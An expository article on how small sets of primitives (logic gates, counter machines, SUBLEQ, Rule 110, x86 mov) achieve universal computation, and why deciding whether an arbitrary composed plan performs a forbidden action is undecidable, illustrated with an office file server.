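# Small sets of permitted actions, universal computation, and why harm in composed plans is undecidable

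## What it means to build plans from a fixed list of actions

Many systems allow only a fixed list of basic operations. An electronic circuit uses a few kinds of logic gate, a processor executes a fixed set of instructions, and an AI agent may have a few tools, such as one for reading files and one for sending email. Each basic operation is a *primitive*, and anything built from primitives is a *plan*. A short list of harmless primitives would make a system safe if every plan built from them were also harmless, or if someone could at least check each plan for harm before it runs.

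Two lines of mathematical results bear on this hope. One began in 1913 with work on logic, and shows that a very short list of primitives is often enough to build any computation. The other began in 1936, and shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every plan built from such a list, whether it will do something forbidden. The second result does not hold for machines with finite memory or for some restricted languages, and it does not rule out checkers that sometimes refuse harmless plans.

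"Harm" is too vague to use in a proof, so the formal results replace it with a *forbidden action*, a specified event that a rule prohibits.

### A small example

Suppose an office server lets staff build plans from four actions. COPY copies all or part of a file over another file or onto the end of it. COMPARE tests whether two values are equal, and the plan can continue differently in each case. REPEAT returns to an earlier step. SEND delivers a file to an address. The contents of the payroll file must never leave the office, and the server enforces this rule by rejecting any SEND that names the payroll file and an outside address.

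A plan can break the rule in two steps, by copying the payroll file into a file called "notes" and then sending "notes" to an outside address. The server permits both operations, and each is usually harmless. This is a *straight-line plan*, a fixed finite sequence of primitives. A *general plan* may also branch and repeat, so its text does not show how many steps it will take.

The administrator of the office server can ask two questions. The *plan-checking question* is whether a given plan ever performs the forbidden action. The *reachability question* is whether some plan built from the permitted primitives can bring about the forbidden action or state. Here the answer to the reachability question is yes, because the two-step plan does so. The administrator still has to check the newsletter plan that a colleague submitted this morning, because that answer doesn't show whether this particular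 plan performs the forbidden action. If the answer had been no, every plan would be acceptable and nobody would need to read any of them.

### Where the difficulty begins

Anyone can check a straight-line plan by stepping through it, provided they know the starting contents of every file and can compute what each primitive does. Stepping through the leaking plan shows that the first step puts the payroll data in "notes" and the second sends it out. A plan of *n* steps takes *n* calculations. Plans with branches can be checked the same way, because the starting contents determine the result of each comparison. So can plans with a fixed number of repeats, since three steps repeated 1,000 times make a straight-line plan of 3,000 steps. The method fails if the plan depends on a file that arrives after the check, because the checker doesn't have that file's contents and can't compute them.

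If a plan repeats *until some condition holds*, it may be impossible to tell from its text when the condition will hold, or whether it ever will. If the files cannot grow, the server has only finitely many possible states, so a plan that runs for long enough must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) observe, in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, that a checker can recognise such a loop when it occurs. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating a state, which requires unlimited memory.

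The reachability question is difficult even for straight-line plans. With *k* possible actions there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> plans of length *n*, so ten actions give 10<sup>20</sup> plans of twenty steps. A checker that goes through all plans of length one, then length two, and so on will eventually find a harmful plan if there is one. If there is none, the search will go on forever unless some further fact about the system limits the length of plans that need checking.

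*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an unbounded loop that fits on one line. The plan checks each even number from 4 upward for two primes that add up to it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds an even number with no such pair. It is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so any test run short enough to be practical will end without the forbidden action.

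Such plans can be very small. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), a paper on how long tiny machines can run before they stop, describes a machine for the Goldbach search with only 25 internal states, which researchers verified in the proof-checking language Lean. It also mentions a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, so the 744-state machine never stops. A proof can therefore settle a single hard case, but no one has yet proved whether the Goldbach machine stops.

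### Algorithms and Turing machines

Proving that no general method exists requires a definition of a method. An *algorithm* is, informally, a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow without insight or luck. Turing (1936) made the idea precise in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A *Turing machine* has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A finite table lists what the machine does for each combination of state and scanned symbol. The machine may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit.

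Turing defended the definition by analyzing what a human clerk does with a pencil and squared paper. The clerk can take in only so many squares at once, can shift attention only a limited distance, and has finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Any operation that seems to need more can be split into smaller steps. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether two long rows of nines are equal, so the clerk compares them digit by digit. Turing conceded that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". In an appendix, he added another kind of evidence by outlining a proof that his definition is equivalent to a very different one that the logician Alonzo Church had recently proposed.

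These primitives are simpler than the office server's, yet Turing used them to design one machine that can simulate any of the others. It reads a coded description of another machine from its tape, then carries out that machine's table step by step. The code can be a number (the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes an integer of 47 digits), so one program can be the input to another. A system that can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time, is *universal*, or Turing-complete.

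The office server is universal, even without SEND, if its files can grow without limit. A plan can simulate a Turing machine by keeping its tape in two files, one for the squares to the left of the scanned square and one for the rest. Copying a symbol from one file to the other moves the machine along the tape, COMPARE finds the right line of the machine's table, and REPEAT starts the next step.

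### Decidable and confirmable questions

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. For example, whether the text of a plan contains the word SEND is decidable, because an algorithm can search the text for it.

A set is *confirmable*, a weaker property than decidable, if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never does for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. Textbooks call such sets recursively enumerable. The plans that at some point perform the forbidden action form a confirmable set, because a procedure can run each plan on a simulated copy of the server and output yes when the action occurs. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, since a yes is conclusive but the lack of one is not. If a set and its complement are both confirmable, then membership is decidable, because we can alternate between the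 two procedures, one step at a time, and one of them will eventually output yes.

A *reduction* is a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. If question A reduces to question B, any algorithm for B also gives an algorithm for A, because we can translate A into B and then run the algorithm for B. So if A has no algorithm, B can't have one either.

### The halting problem

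The *halting problem* asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm decides it, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose that an algorithm D did decide it. Given the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, D always finishes, and it outputs yes if *p* halts on *x* and no if it does not.
2. Use D as a part of a new program *q*. Given the text of a program *p*, *q* first runs D to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text. If D outputs yes, *q* enters an endless loop. If D outputs no, *q* stops at once.
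3. Now run *q* on the text of *q*. If D outputs yes, meaning that *q* halts on its own text, then *q* loops forever and D was wrong. If D outputs no, then *q* stops and D was wrong again.
4. D was supposed to be right about every program, so there is no such D.

Programmers routinely run a program on its own text when they compile a compiler with itself. The program *q* is also ordinary, since it consists of D and a few extra lines. Applied to any proposed checker, the argument produces a program on which that checker gives a wrong answer or never finishes.

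If a program halts, running it will eventually confirm that. No procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever, because alternating between that procedure and running the program would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness* that people can still write analysers that give correct answers for particular programs, and that existing tools do so for very large classes of programs.

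### From halting to forbidden actions

The halting problem reduces to the plan-checking question. For any program *p* and input *x*, one can write an office plan that simulates *p* on *x* in scratch files, without actually carrying out any of *p*'s own SEND steps, and then leaks the payroll data through "notes" if the simulation halts. This plan performs the forbidden action exactly when *p* halts on *x*, so a checker that always answered the plan-checking question would also solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle describes plans of this form as "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". Every harmful plan can therefore be confirmed as harmful, but any procedure that eventually approves every harmless plan must also approve at least one harmful plan.

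Turing's paper never mentions halting, but one of its results is even closer to the question of forbidden actions. Its machines are meant to print digits forever, and its central theorem is that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits. From this Turing derived that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. If printing 0 is the forbidden action, this is the plan-checking question. Turing's proof was indirect. To work out whether a machine prints infinitely many zeros, one could apply a checker for "ever prints 0" to copies of the machine in which another mark replaces the first zero, the first two zeros, and so on. Hamkins and Nenu prove the result directly, following the four steps above, with a program that prints 0 exactly when the supposed checker predicts that it will not. Rice's theorem later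 extended the result from single actions to almost any property of what a program does.

Credit for the halting problem is more complicated than textbooks suggest. Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential proof to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, though they consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of the proof in a journal in 1965, and several readers disputed it. His version, reproduced by the blogger egdaylight, is a few lines of code built around a function T that is supposed to determine whether any given routine terminates. According to *On Turing machines* (2022), an essay on Lawrence Paulson's website, Strachey claimed that Turing had told him in person about a proof for the actual halting problem.

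### Sound and complete filters

A *syntactic filter* is an algorithm that admits or refuses a plan by examining its text, without relying on running it to the end. The filter is *sound* if it never admits a harmful plan and *complete* if it admits every harmless one. Either property is easy to get alone because, as Meyer notes, a filter that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

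Some authors swap the terms "soundness" and "completeness", whose meanings depend on what the tool is looking for. In Meyer's example, a program analysis wrongly reports that some live code is dead, meaning that it can never run. In a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, this mistake is a false alarm and so a failure of completeness. In a compiler that deletes dead code, it removes something the program needs and is a failure of soundness. Smaragdakis describes the swap in lecture slides on program analysis, writing that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

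A filter that always finished and was both sound and complete would answer the plan-checking question for every plan. No such filter exists on a universal system, so a designer has to give up at least one of these properties. The office administrator could refuse every plan that contains REPEAT and step through each of the others to check for a leak. If the starting files are known, this filter always finishes and never admits a plan that leaks. It admits every harmless plan without a loop, but it is incomplete because it refuses harmless plans with loops, such as one that sends the same newsletter to each address on a list.

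## Which sets of logic gates can build every circuit (from 1913)

A logic gate takes one or more bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit. AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A *truth table* lists the output for every combination of inputs, so a table for *n* inputs has 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. A circuit connects gates so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others, and a circuit without loops is a straight-line plan.

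A set of gates is *functionally complete* if circuits built from it can produce every finite truth table. There are 16 truth tables for two inputs, 256 for three and 65,536 for four, but a single kind of gate can be enough to produce them all.

### Building everything from NAND

NAND outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The familiar gates follow from it.

| Gate | Built from NAND | NAND gates needed |
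|---|---|---|
| NOT A | A NAND A | 1 |
| A AND B | C NAND C, where C = A NAND B | 2 |
| A OR B | (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B) | 3 |
| A XOR B | (A NAND C) NAND (B NAND C), where C = A NAND B | 4 |

To check one row of XOR, let A be 1 and B be 0. Then C is 1 NAND 0, which is 1. A NAND C is 1 NAND 1, which is 0, and B NAND C is 0 NAND 1, which is 1. The last gate computes 0 NAND 1, which is 1, the correct output for XOR. The circuit needs only four gates because it computes C once and uses it twice.

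A standard recipe extends this to every truth table. Each row with output 1 becomes an AND of all the inputs, with NOT in front of those that are 0 in that row, and OR joins the results. For example, the majority gate outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Four rows of its table have output 1, and the row 0, 1, 1 becomes (NOT A) AND B AND C. If no row has output 1, the circuit is A AND (NOT A), which always outputs 0. The recipe uses only NOT, AND and OR, so NAND gates can build the whole circuit. The circuit can be much larger than necessary, since a table for 20 inputs has more than a million rows.

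The result is usually named after the logician Henry Sheffer, for his 1913 paper *A set of five independent postulates for Boolean algebras*. But Sheffer mainly used NOR, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0 and is also complete by itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell attached Sheffer's name to NAND in the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*. Before Sheffer, Charles Sanders Peirce had found the result by 1880 but didn't publish it, and Edward Stamm published a version in 1911.

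### Post's criterion

In 1941 the logician Emil Post published a complete account of what any set of gates can build. It includes a short test, based on five classes of gates, for whether a set can build every circuit (functional completeness).

| Class | A gate belongs if | Examples | Why NAND does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-preserving | it outputs 1 when all inputs are 1 | AND, OR | 1 NAND 1 is 0 |
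| Falsity-preserving | it outputs 0 when all inputs are 0 | AND, OR, XOR | 0 NAND 0 is 1 |
| Monotone | changing inputs from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0 | AND, OR, majority | going from 1, 0 to 1, 1 changes the output from 1 to 0 |
| Affine | each input either always affects the output or never does | XOR, NOT | changing B affects the output only when A is 1 |
| Self-dual | flipping every input always flips the output | NOT, majority | 0, 1 and 1, 0 both give 1 |

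A set of gates is functionally complete exactly when none of the five classes contains the whole set. Different gates can fall outside different classes. AND and NOT together are complete, for example, because AND is neither affine nor self-dual and NOT is outside the other three classes.

Half of the proof is easy, because composition preserves each of the five properties. For example, if one input to a circuit of AND and OR gates changes from 0 to 1, each gate it feeds either keeps its output or changes it from 0 to 1. The same is true of the gates those outputs feed, and so on to the end of the circuit, so the final output can't fall from 1 to 0. The output of NOT does fall when its input rises, so no circuit of AND and OR gates, however large, can act as NOT. Adding wires that always carry 0 or 1 doesn't help, because constants are monotone too.

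The other half of the proof shows that any set with at least one gate outside each class can build every circuit.

1. Take a gate that is not falsity-preserving and connect all its inputs to one wire. It outputs 1 when the wire carries 0, so the result is either NOT or a constant 1. The same trick with a gate that is not truth-preserving gives either NOT or a constant 0.
2. If step 1 gave only the two constants, take a gate that is not monotone. For some setting of its other inputs, raising one input lowers the output. Use the constants to hold the other inputs at that setting, and the gate acts as NOT.
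3. If step 1 gave NOT, take a gate that is not self-dual. Its table has a row whose output stays the same when every input flips. Connect a wire *x* to the inputs that are 1 in that row, and NOT *x* to the rest. The output is now the same for both values of *x*, so it is a constant, and NOT turns it into the other constant.
4. Either way, NOT and both constants are now available. Take a gate that is not affine. Every truth table is a sum of products of its inputs, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and this gate's sum must contain a product of at least two inputs. (In this arithmetic AND is *xy* and NAND is *xy* + 1.) Suitable constants on all but two inputs leave *xy* + *ax* + *by* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1. Putting NOT on *x* if *b* is 1, on *y* if *a* is 1, and on the output if necessary leaves *xy*, which is AND.

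AND and NOT are enough to build every circuit. They give OR, since A OR B is the same as NOT ((NOT A) AND (NOT B)), and the recipe for truth tables uses only AND, OR and NOT.

The criterion also explains why NAND and NOR are the only two-input gates that are complete on their own. Such a gate must output 0 for the inputs 1, 1 and output 1 for 0, 0. Only four of the 16 possible truth tables do this. Two are NAND and NOR. The remaining two apply NOT to one input and ignore the other, so they are self-dual and therefore not complete.

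Post's full account describes every *clone*, a set of truth tables where combining members always gives another member. There are infinitely many clones, but each can be generated from a finite list of gates, and every clone except the one containing all truth tables lies inside at least one of the five classes. The diagram showing which clones contain which is now called Post's lattice. Allowing signals three values instead of two makes the classification far more complicated, with uncountably many clones.

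### What removing a primitive achieves

A designer who has AND, OR and NOT gates can remove OR and still build the same circuits, because AND and NOT can reproduce it. Removing NOT limits what the designer can build, because AND and OR are both monotone. In general, removing primitives limits what people can build only if the remaining ones share a property that composition preserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such properties "hereditary".

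A small addition can make a limited set complete. AND and XOR are both falsity-preserving, so no circuit made only from them can output 1 when all its inputs are 0. Adding a wire that always carries 1 makes the set complete, because A XOR 1 is NOT A, and AND and NOT together can build every circuit.

The same reasoning applies to the office server. Suppose the administrator responds to the two-step payroll leak by removing COPY. A plan can still leak payroll data using COMPARE and SEND, by comparing the first character of the payroll file with each letter of the alphabet and sending out a harmless file whose name begins with the matching letter. If the administrator instead limits SEND to addresses inside the office, and nothing else moves data out, every primitive preserves the property that no payroll data has left. Every plan then preserves it too, including plans that repeat forever.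 The answer to the reachability question is therefore no, although the server can still simulate any Turing machine.

For gates, Post's five classes are a complete list of the properties to look for. Nobody has such a list for file servers in general, so the designer has to find a suitable property and prove that each primitive preserves it.

### Quantum gates and approximation

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the *qubit*. The possible states of one isolated qubit correspond to points on a sphere, and a one-qubit gate rotates the sphere. These rotations form a continuum, but a finite list of gates has only countably many finite sequences, so it cannot produce every rotation exactly. A quantum gate set is therefore called universal if its sequences can approximate every possible gate as closely as desired. Adding a gate with a freely adjustable angle does not solve the problem, because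 nothing protects such a gate from small errors in the angle, as Kuperberg (2023) explains in *Breaking the cubic barrier in the Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*.

The Solovay–Kitaev theorem shows that the approximating sequences can be short. Suppose a finite gate set is universal and contains the inverse of each of its gates. Then for any target gate and any allowed error ε, an ordinary computer can efficiently find a sequence within ε of the target, using at most a constant times (log 1/ε)<sup>α</sup> gates, where the exponent α depends on the algorithm. Any such gate set can therefore replace any other with a modest increase in the number of gates. Removing a gate achieves little if the rest are still universal, because a fairly short sequence of them can approximate it to within any chosen error.

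Most of these algorithms rely on sequences that nearly cancel. Let *s* and *t* be two rotations, each within a small distance ε of doing nothing. Performing *s*, then *t*, then undoing *s*, then undoing *t* takes a sequence four times as long and gives a rotation within roughly ε<sup>2</sup> of doing nothing. Repeating the construction *k* times multiplies the length by 4<sup>*k*</sup> and log(1/ε) by 2<sup>*k*</sup>, so the length grows as the square of log(1/ε). An algorithm can then combine these progressively smaller rotations to approach the target, which may raise the exponent above 2.

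The standard version, given in Dawson and Nielsen's review *The Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, has an exponent of 3.97. An algorithm by Alexei Kitaev, Alexander Shen and Mikhail Vyalyi lowered it to just above 3, which remained the general record for over 20 years. Kuperberg steered more efficiently and used more efficient cancelling sequences, which Abdelrhman Elkasapy and Andreas Thom had discovered while studying a different problem. This lowered the exponent to any value above 1.44042 for systems of any fixed size.

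For single qubits, *Improved almost laws for SO(3)* (Yehuda, 2026) lowered this to any exponent above 1.1375. Each step of the construction doubles the length of the sequence. After successive steps, a small error has been raised to the power 2, 5, 8, 15, 28 and so on, where each number after the first three is the sum of the previous three. These powers grow by a factor of about 1.839 per step, so the limit on the exponent is log 2 / log 1.839, or about 1.1375.

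Gate sets without inverses are harder to work with, because the cancelling sequences have to undo rotations. In *Breaking the cubic barrier for the inverse-free Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, Bouland, Shyaka and Zhang (2026) lowered the exponent for one qubit to 2.988, from above 8 in the previous algorithm.

Constants vary between algorithms, so the easiest way to compare the exponents is to look at how much the gate count grows when the required number of correct digits doubles.

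| Method | Exponent α | Growth in gate count when the digits double |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Nielsen | 3.97 | about 15.7 times |
| Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi | just above 3 | about 8 times |
| Kuperberg | just above 1.4404 | about 2.7 times |
| Yehuda, one qubit | just above 1.1375 | about 2.2 times |
| Bouland and colleagues, one qubit, no inverses | 2.988 | about 7.9 times |

No method can have an exponent below 1. With *k* gates there are only *k*<sup>*ℓ*</sup> sequences of length *ℓ*, and getting within ε of every one-qubit rotation takes on the order of 1/ε<sup>3</sup> different sequences, because specifying a rotation takes three numbers. So *ℓ* must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε). Algorithms for some special gate sets achieve this growth rate, but it is unclear whether cancelling sequences can do the same for general sets. *A unipotent witness* (Keren, 2026) proves that a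 sequence of length *L* built to cancel in this way can raise a small error to at most the power *L*/2. The four-step sequence above reaches this limit. The limit alone doesn't exclude exponents arbitrarily close to 1, since log *L* / log(*L*/2) approaches 1 as *L* grows.

### The Clifford gates

The *Clifford gates* are a widely used family that is not universal. They include the Hadamard gate, a half-turn of the sphere about a tilted axis; the S gate, a quarter-turn about the vertical axis; and CNOT, which flips one qubit when another is 1. Combining the one-qubit Clifford gates produces only 24 rotations, the ones that carry a cube onto itself. *Quantum Computation with Topological Codes* (2015) points out that a finite group like this cannot cover all the operations on a qubit.

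With CNOT, Clifford circuits can act jointly on many qubits and produce states with no classical counterpart. But an ordinary computer can simulate these circuits efficiently, by a theorem of Daniel Gottesman and Emanuel Knill. Describing a general state of *n* qubits takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. If the qubits all start at 0, though, the computer can identify a Clifford circuit's state by listing *n* operations that leave it unchanged. Each operation is a product of *Pauli gates*, which are half-turns about three perpendicular axes. A Clifford gate converts every such product into another one, apart from a possible change of sign, and composition preserves this property too. The computer therefore only has to update the list after each gate.

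The T gate, an eighth of a turn about the vertical axis, doesn't have this property because it converts one of the Pauli gates into a mixture of two. *Efficient Fault-Tolerant Single Qubit Gate Approximation And Universal Quantum Computation* (2024) notes that adding T to the Clifford gates makes them universal. No efficient classical method is known for simulating circuits with many T gates. The combined set is also one of the special sets with the best possible exponent, 1.

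### Why complete gate sets do not bring undecidability

Functional completeness concerns finite circuits, and a checker can test a finite circuit exhaustively by trying every input. Suppose the forbidden action is a 1 on a particular output wire. A circuit with *n* input wires has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, so 20 wires take about a million runs and 64 take about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The larger number may be impractical, but the procedure always finishes with the right answer. A finite quantum circuit can also be checked, since a classical computer can calculate its output probabilities to any desired precision, given enough time.

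The reachability question is also decidable for gates. A program can find every truth table on *n* inputs that a gate set can produce. It starts with the tables of the inputs themselves, applies each gate to every combination of tables found so far, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. It must eventually stop because there are only 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> tables. With AND and OR on two inputs, A and B, it adds A AND B and A OR B, then stops with four of the 16 tables. With NAND, it finds all 16.

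A limited gate set does not necessarily make circuits easier to check. In 1979, Harry Lewis proved that if a gate set can build "A and not B", deciding whether any input makes a formula produce a 1 is *NP-complete*, or as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify. The "A and not B" gate is falsity-preserving, so it is not functionally complete by itself. Lewis also showed that the question has a fast algorithm for all gate sets that cannot build it.

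A circuit can test whether any even number up to a fixed size is the sum of two primes, and checking that circuit on every possible input will eventually finish. Searching through all even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture requires repetition and memory that can grow, which gates wired without loops can't provide.

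## How few instructions a general-purpose computer needs (from 1936)

A computer that can repeat steps and use growing memory needs very few instructions, and some designs need only one.

### Turing's universal machine

The universal machine has one fixed table of rules and reads from its tape the table of the machine it simulates. Turing devised a code for writing these tables as text. D followed by one or more As stands for a state, and D followed by zero or more Cs stands for a symbol. D alone is a blank, DC is 0 and DCC is 1. When the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately is in state 1 on a blank square, it prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2. The code for this rule is DADDCRDAA. Semicolons separate one rule from the next.

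On its tape, after the other machine's rules, the universal machine writes a record of that machine's tape, with the machine's current state marked next to the scanned square. It then finds the rule that matches that state and the symbol in the square, writes a new record with the changes the rule requires, and repeats the process from the new record. Turing reached this design by imagining a machine with another machine's rules built in, then observing that the rules could be "taken out and exchanged for others".

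The fixed table can be small. In 1956 Claude Shannon showed that two symbols are enough if there are enough states, but that one state is never enough. Yurii Rogozhin later found a universal machine with four states, six symbols and only 22 rules.

New behaviour therefore requires new data but no new primitives. On the office server, someone could submit a plan that reads a file called "script" and carries out the steps written there. The text of the plan never changes, so an administrator who approved it last month has also approved anything that people write in "script" today. A filter that checks such a plan must also read the files the plan uses.

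### Counter machines

Marvin Minsky found even simpler primitives. A *counter machine* has a few registers, or counters, each containing a whole number that can be 0 or as large as necessary. It has two instructions:

- **Increment:** add 1 to register *r* and go to the next instruction.
- **Decrement or jump:** if register *r* contains 0, jump to instruction *n*. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to the next instruction.

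The following program adds register B to register A, using a register Z that always contains 0.

1. If B is 0, jump to 4. Otherwise subtract 1 from B.
2. Add 1 to A.
3. If Z is 0, jump to 1. Otherwise subtract 1 from Z.
4. Stop.

If A starts at 3 and B at 2, the program runs the loop twice and leaves 5 in A. Since Z is always 0, instruction 3 always jumps, so the machine doesn't need a separate instruction for unconditional jumps.

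Counters can replace a Turing machine's tape. If the tape uses only the symbols 0 and 1, with 0 for blank squares, the squares on each side of the scanned square can be read as a binary number whose last digit is the square nearest the scanned one. For example, if the squares to the left are 1, 0, 1, the left-hand number is 5. When the machine moves right, the symbol it leaves behind becomes the last digit of the left-hand number, so 5 becomes 10 if that symbol is 0 and 11 if it is 1. The newly scanned symbol is the remainder when the right-hand number is divided by 2.

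A third register provides scratch space for this arithmetic. To double a number, the program repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and then adds 1 twice to the scratch register. When the number reaches 0, the program moves the total back. The program's current position records the Turing machine's internal state. Three registers are therefore enough to simulate any Turing machine.

### Packing many counters into two

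Two counters are also enough, as Minsky first showed in 1961, according to *Real time counter machines*. The method packs all the registers into one number by using their values as exponents of different primes. The blog post *Minsky the Theorist* (2016) gives the code for three registers *a*, *b* and *c* as 2<sup>*a*</sup>3<sup>*b*</sup>5<sup>*c*</sup>. No information is lost, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. One counter holds the encoded number, and the other is scratch space for testing and changing it.

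With two registers containing 2 and 1, the packed number is 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup>, or 12.

| Operation on the registers | Operation on the packed number | Result, starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first | Multiply by 2 | 24, so the registers are 3 and 1 |
| Add 1 to the second | Multiply by 3 | 36, so the registers are 2 and 2 |
| Subtract 1 from the first | Divide by 2 | 6, so the registers are 1 and 1 |
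| Subtract 1 from the second | Divide by 3 | 4, so the registers are 2 and 0 |
| Test whether the second is 0 | See whether dividing by 3 leaves a remainder | No remainder, so it is not 0 |

To divide by 3, the program repeatedly subtracts 3 from the packed number and adds 1 to the scratch counter. Starting from 12, it ends with 4 in the scratch counter and nothing left over. Starting from 4, it subtracts 3 once and has 1 left over, so the second register must be 0. The program then restores the 4 by adding back 3 for each 1 in the scratch counter, plus the remainder.

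This machine is too slow to be practical. Twenty squares of tape can represent a number of about a million. Encoding that number as 2 to the power of a million gives a number with more than 300,000 digits, and the machine has to count through it in steps of one.

A two-counter machine is universal only if someone encodes the input beforehand and decodes the output afterwards. In *HAKMEM* (1972), a collection by Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, Schroeppel reports a proof that no two-counter machine can start with *N* in one counter and produce 2<sup>*N*</sup>, although a Turing machine can do this easily. If the machine starts with 2<sup>*N*</sup> instead, it can produce 2 to the power 2<sup>*N*</sup>. A three-counter machine can compute any computable function of one number without this encoding and decoding.

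Given a Turing machine and its starting tape, an algorithm can calculate the packed number and write a two-counter program that begins by adding 1 that many times. This program starts with both counters at 0 and halts exactly when the Turing machine does, so the halting problem is undecidable even for two-counter machines.

Researchers still use counter machines to prove that new systems are universal, because they only have to translate two instructions. *Small universal multiset reaction systems* (2026) uses this method for a model in which reactions consume some elements and produce others. The subtraction reaction needs at least three copies of a register's element, which means the register's value is at least 1. When the value is 0, that reaction can't happen, and a different one leads to the jump.

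### A computer with one instruction

A processor needs only one instruction, much as a circuit needs only NAND gates. The best-known example is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (Mazonka and Kolodin, 2011) defines it on an endless row of memory cells, each containing an integer. The instruction has three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number in cell A from the number in cell B and stores the result in B. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to the instruction at C. Otherwise, it continues to the next instruction.

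SUBLEQ can add by subtracting a negative number. Let cell X contain 3, cell Y contain 4 and cell Z contain 0. In all three instructions below, C is the address of the next instruction, so the program continues in order whether or not it jumps.

| Instruction | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract X from Z | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Subtract Z from Y | 3 | 7 | −3 |
| Subtract Z from Z | 3 | 7 | 0 |

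The sum, 7, is now in Y, and Z is back at 0 for its next use.

Translating Minsky's two instructions into SUBLEQ is enough to prove it universal. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) does this for a slightly restricted version of SUBLEQ. Increment takes one instruction, which subtracts a cell containing −1 from the register. Decrement-or-jump takes five instructions in the restricted version but only two in ordinary SUBLEQ. The first of these two subtracts 0 from the register and jumps to *n* if the result is 0, and the second subtracts 1.

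Farhad Mavaddat and Behrooz Parhami described a one-instruction computer of this type in 1988. Mazonka and Kolodin built 28 SUBLEQ processors on a chip costing about $30 and wrote a compiler that translates a simplified version of the programming language C into SUBLEQ. Each processor has only 2,048 bytes of memory, so it has finitely many states and is not strictly universal.

On such a machine, a rule about which instructions a program may contain is useless, because every program uses the same single instruction. A rule about which memory cells the instructions may refer to can also fail, because SUBLEQ programs often change their own instructions as they run. For example, Mazonka and Kolodin reproduce a five-instruction program that prints "hello, world". After printing each letter, it adds 1 to the address in its printing instruction, which then points to the next letter. A filter that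 searched a program's text for the address of a secret cell could miss a program that calculates the address and writes it into an instruction as it runs.

### Systems that turned out to be universal

Turing and Minsky set out to build computers. Other systems have turned out to be universal although their designers had no such aim.

**Rule 110** updates an infinite row of 0s and 1s, changing all positions at once. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting with a single 1, the five positions ending at that 1 change like this:

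| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 |

Matthew Cook proved that this rule can simulate any Turing machine. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a procedure for translating a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. The procedure first converts the machine into a *tag system*, which repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end, depending on what it removed. After one more conversion, small patterns that travel along the row represent the symbols, and collisions between these patterns carry out the reading and adding. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts. If producing that sequence is the forbidden action, no algorithm can decide for every such starting row whether Rule 110 will perform it.

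The proof assumes an infinite row, with a suitable pattern repeating forever on each side of the central part. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the construction works only for tag systems and starting strings that meet certain conditions, though a universal tag system is among those that qualify. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the simulation takes only polynomial time, whereas Cook's first version seemed to need exponential time.

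The mov instruction on x86 processors, the kind in many personal computers, copies data from one place to another. Dolan proved in *mov is Turing-complete* that it can simulate any Turing machine, even though it can't compare values or jump. To test whether two registers contain the same memory address, a program stores 0 at the address in the first register and 1 at the address in the second, then reads from the first address. It gets 1 if the addresses are the same, because the 1 has overwritten the 0, and 0 if they differ. It can then choose between two values by placing them in neighbouring memory cells and using the 0 or 1 to select which cell to read.

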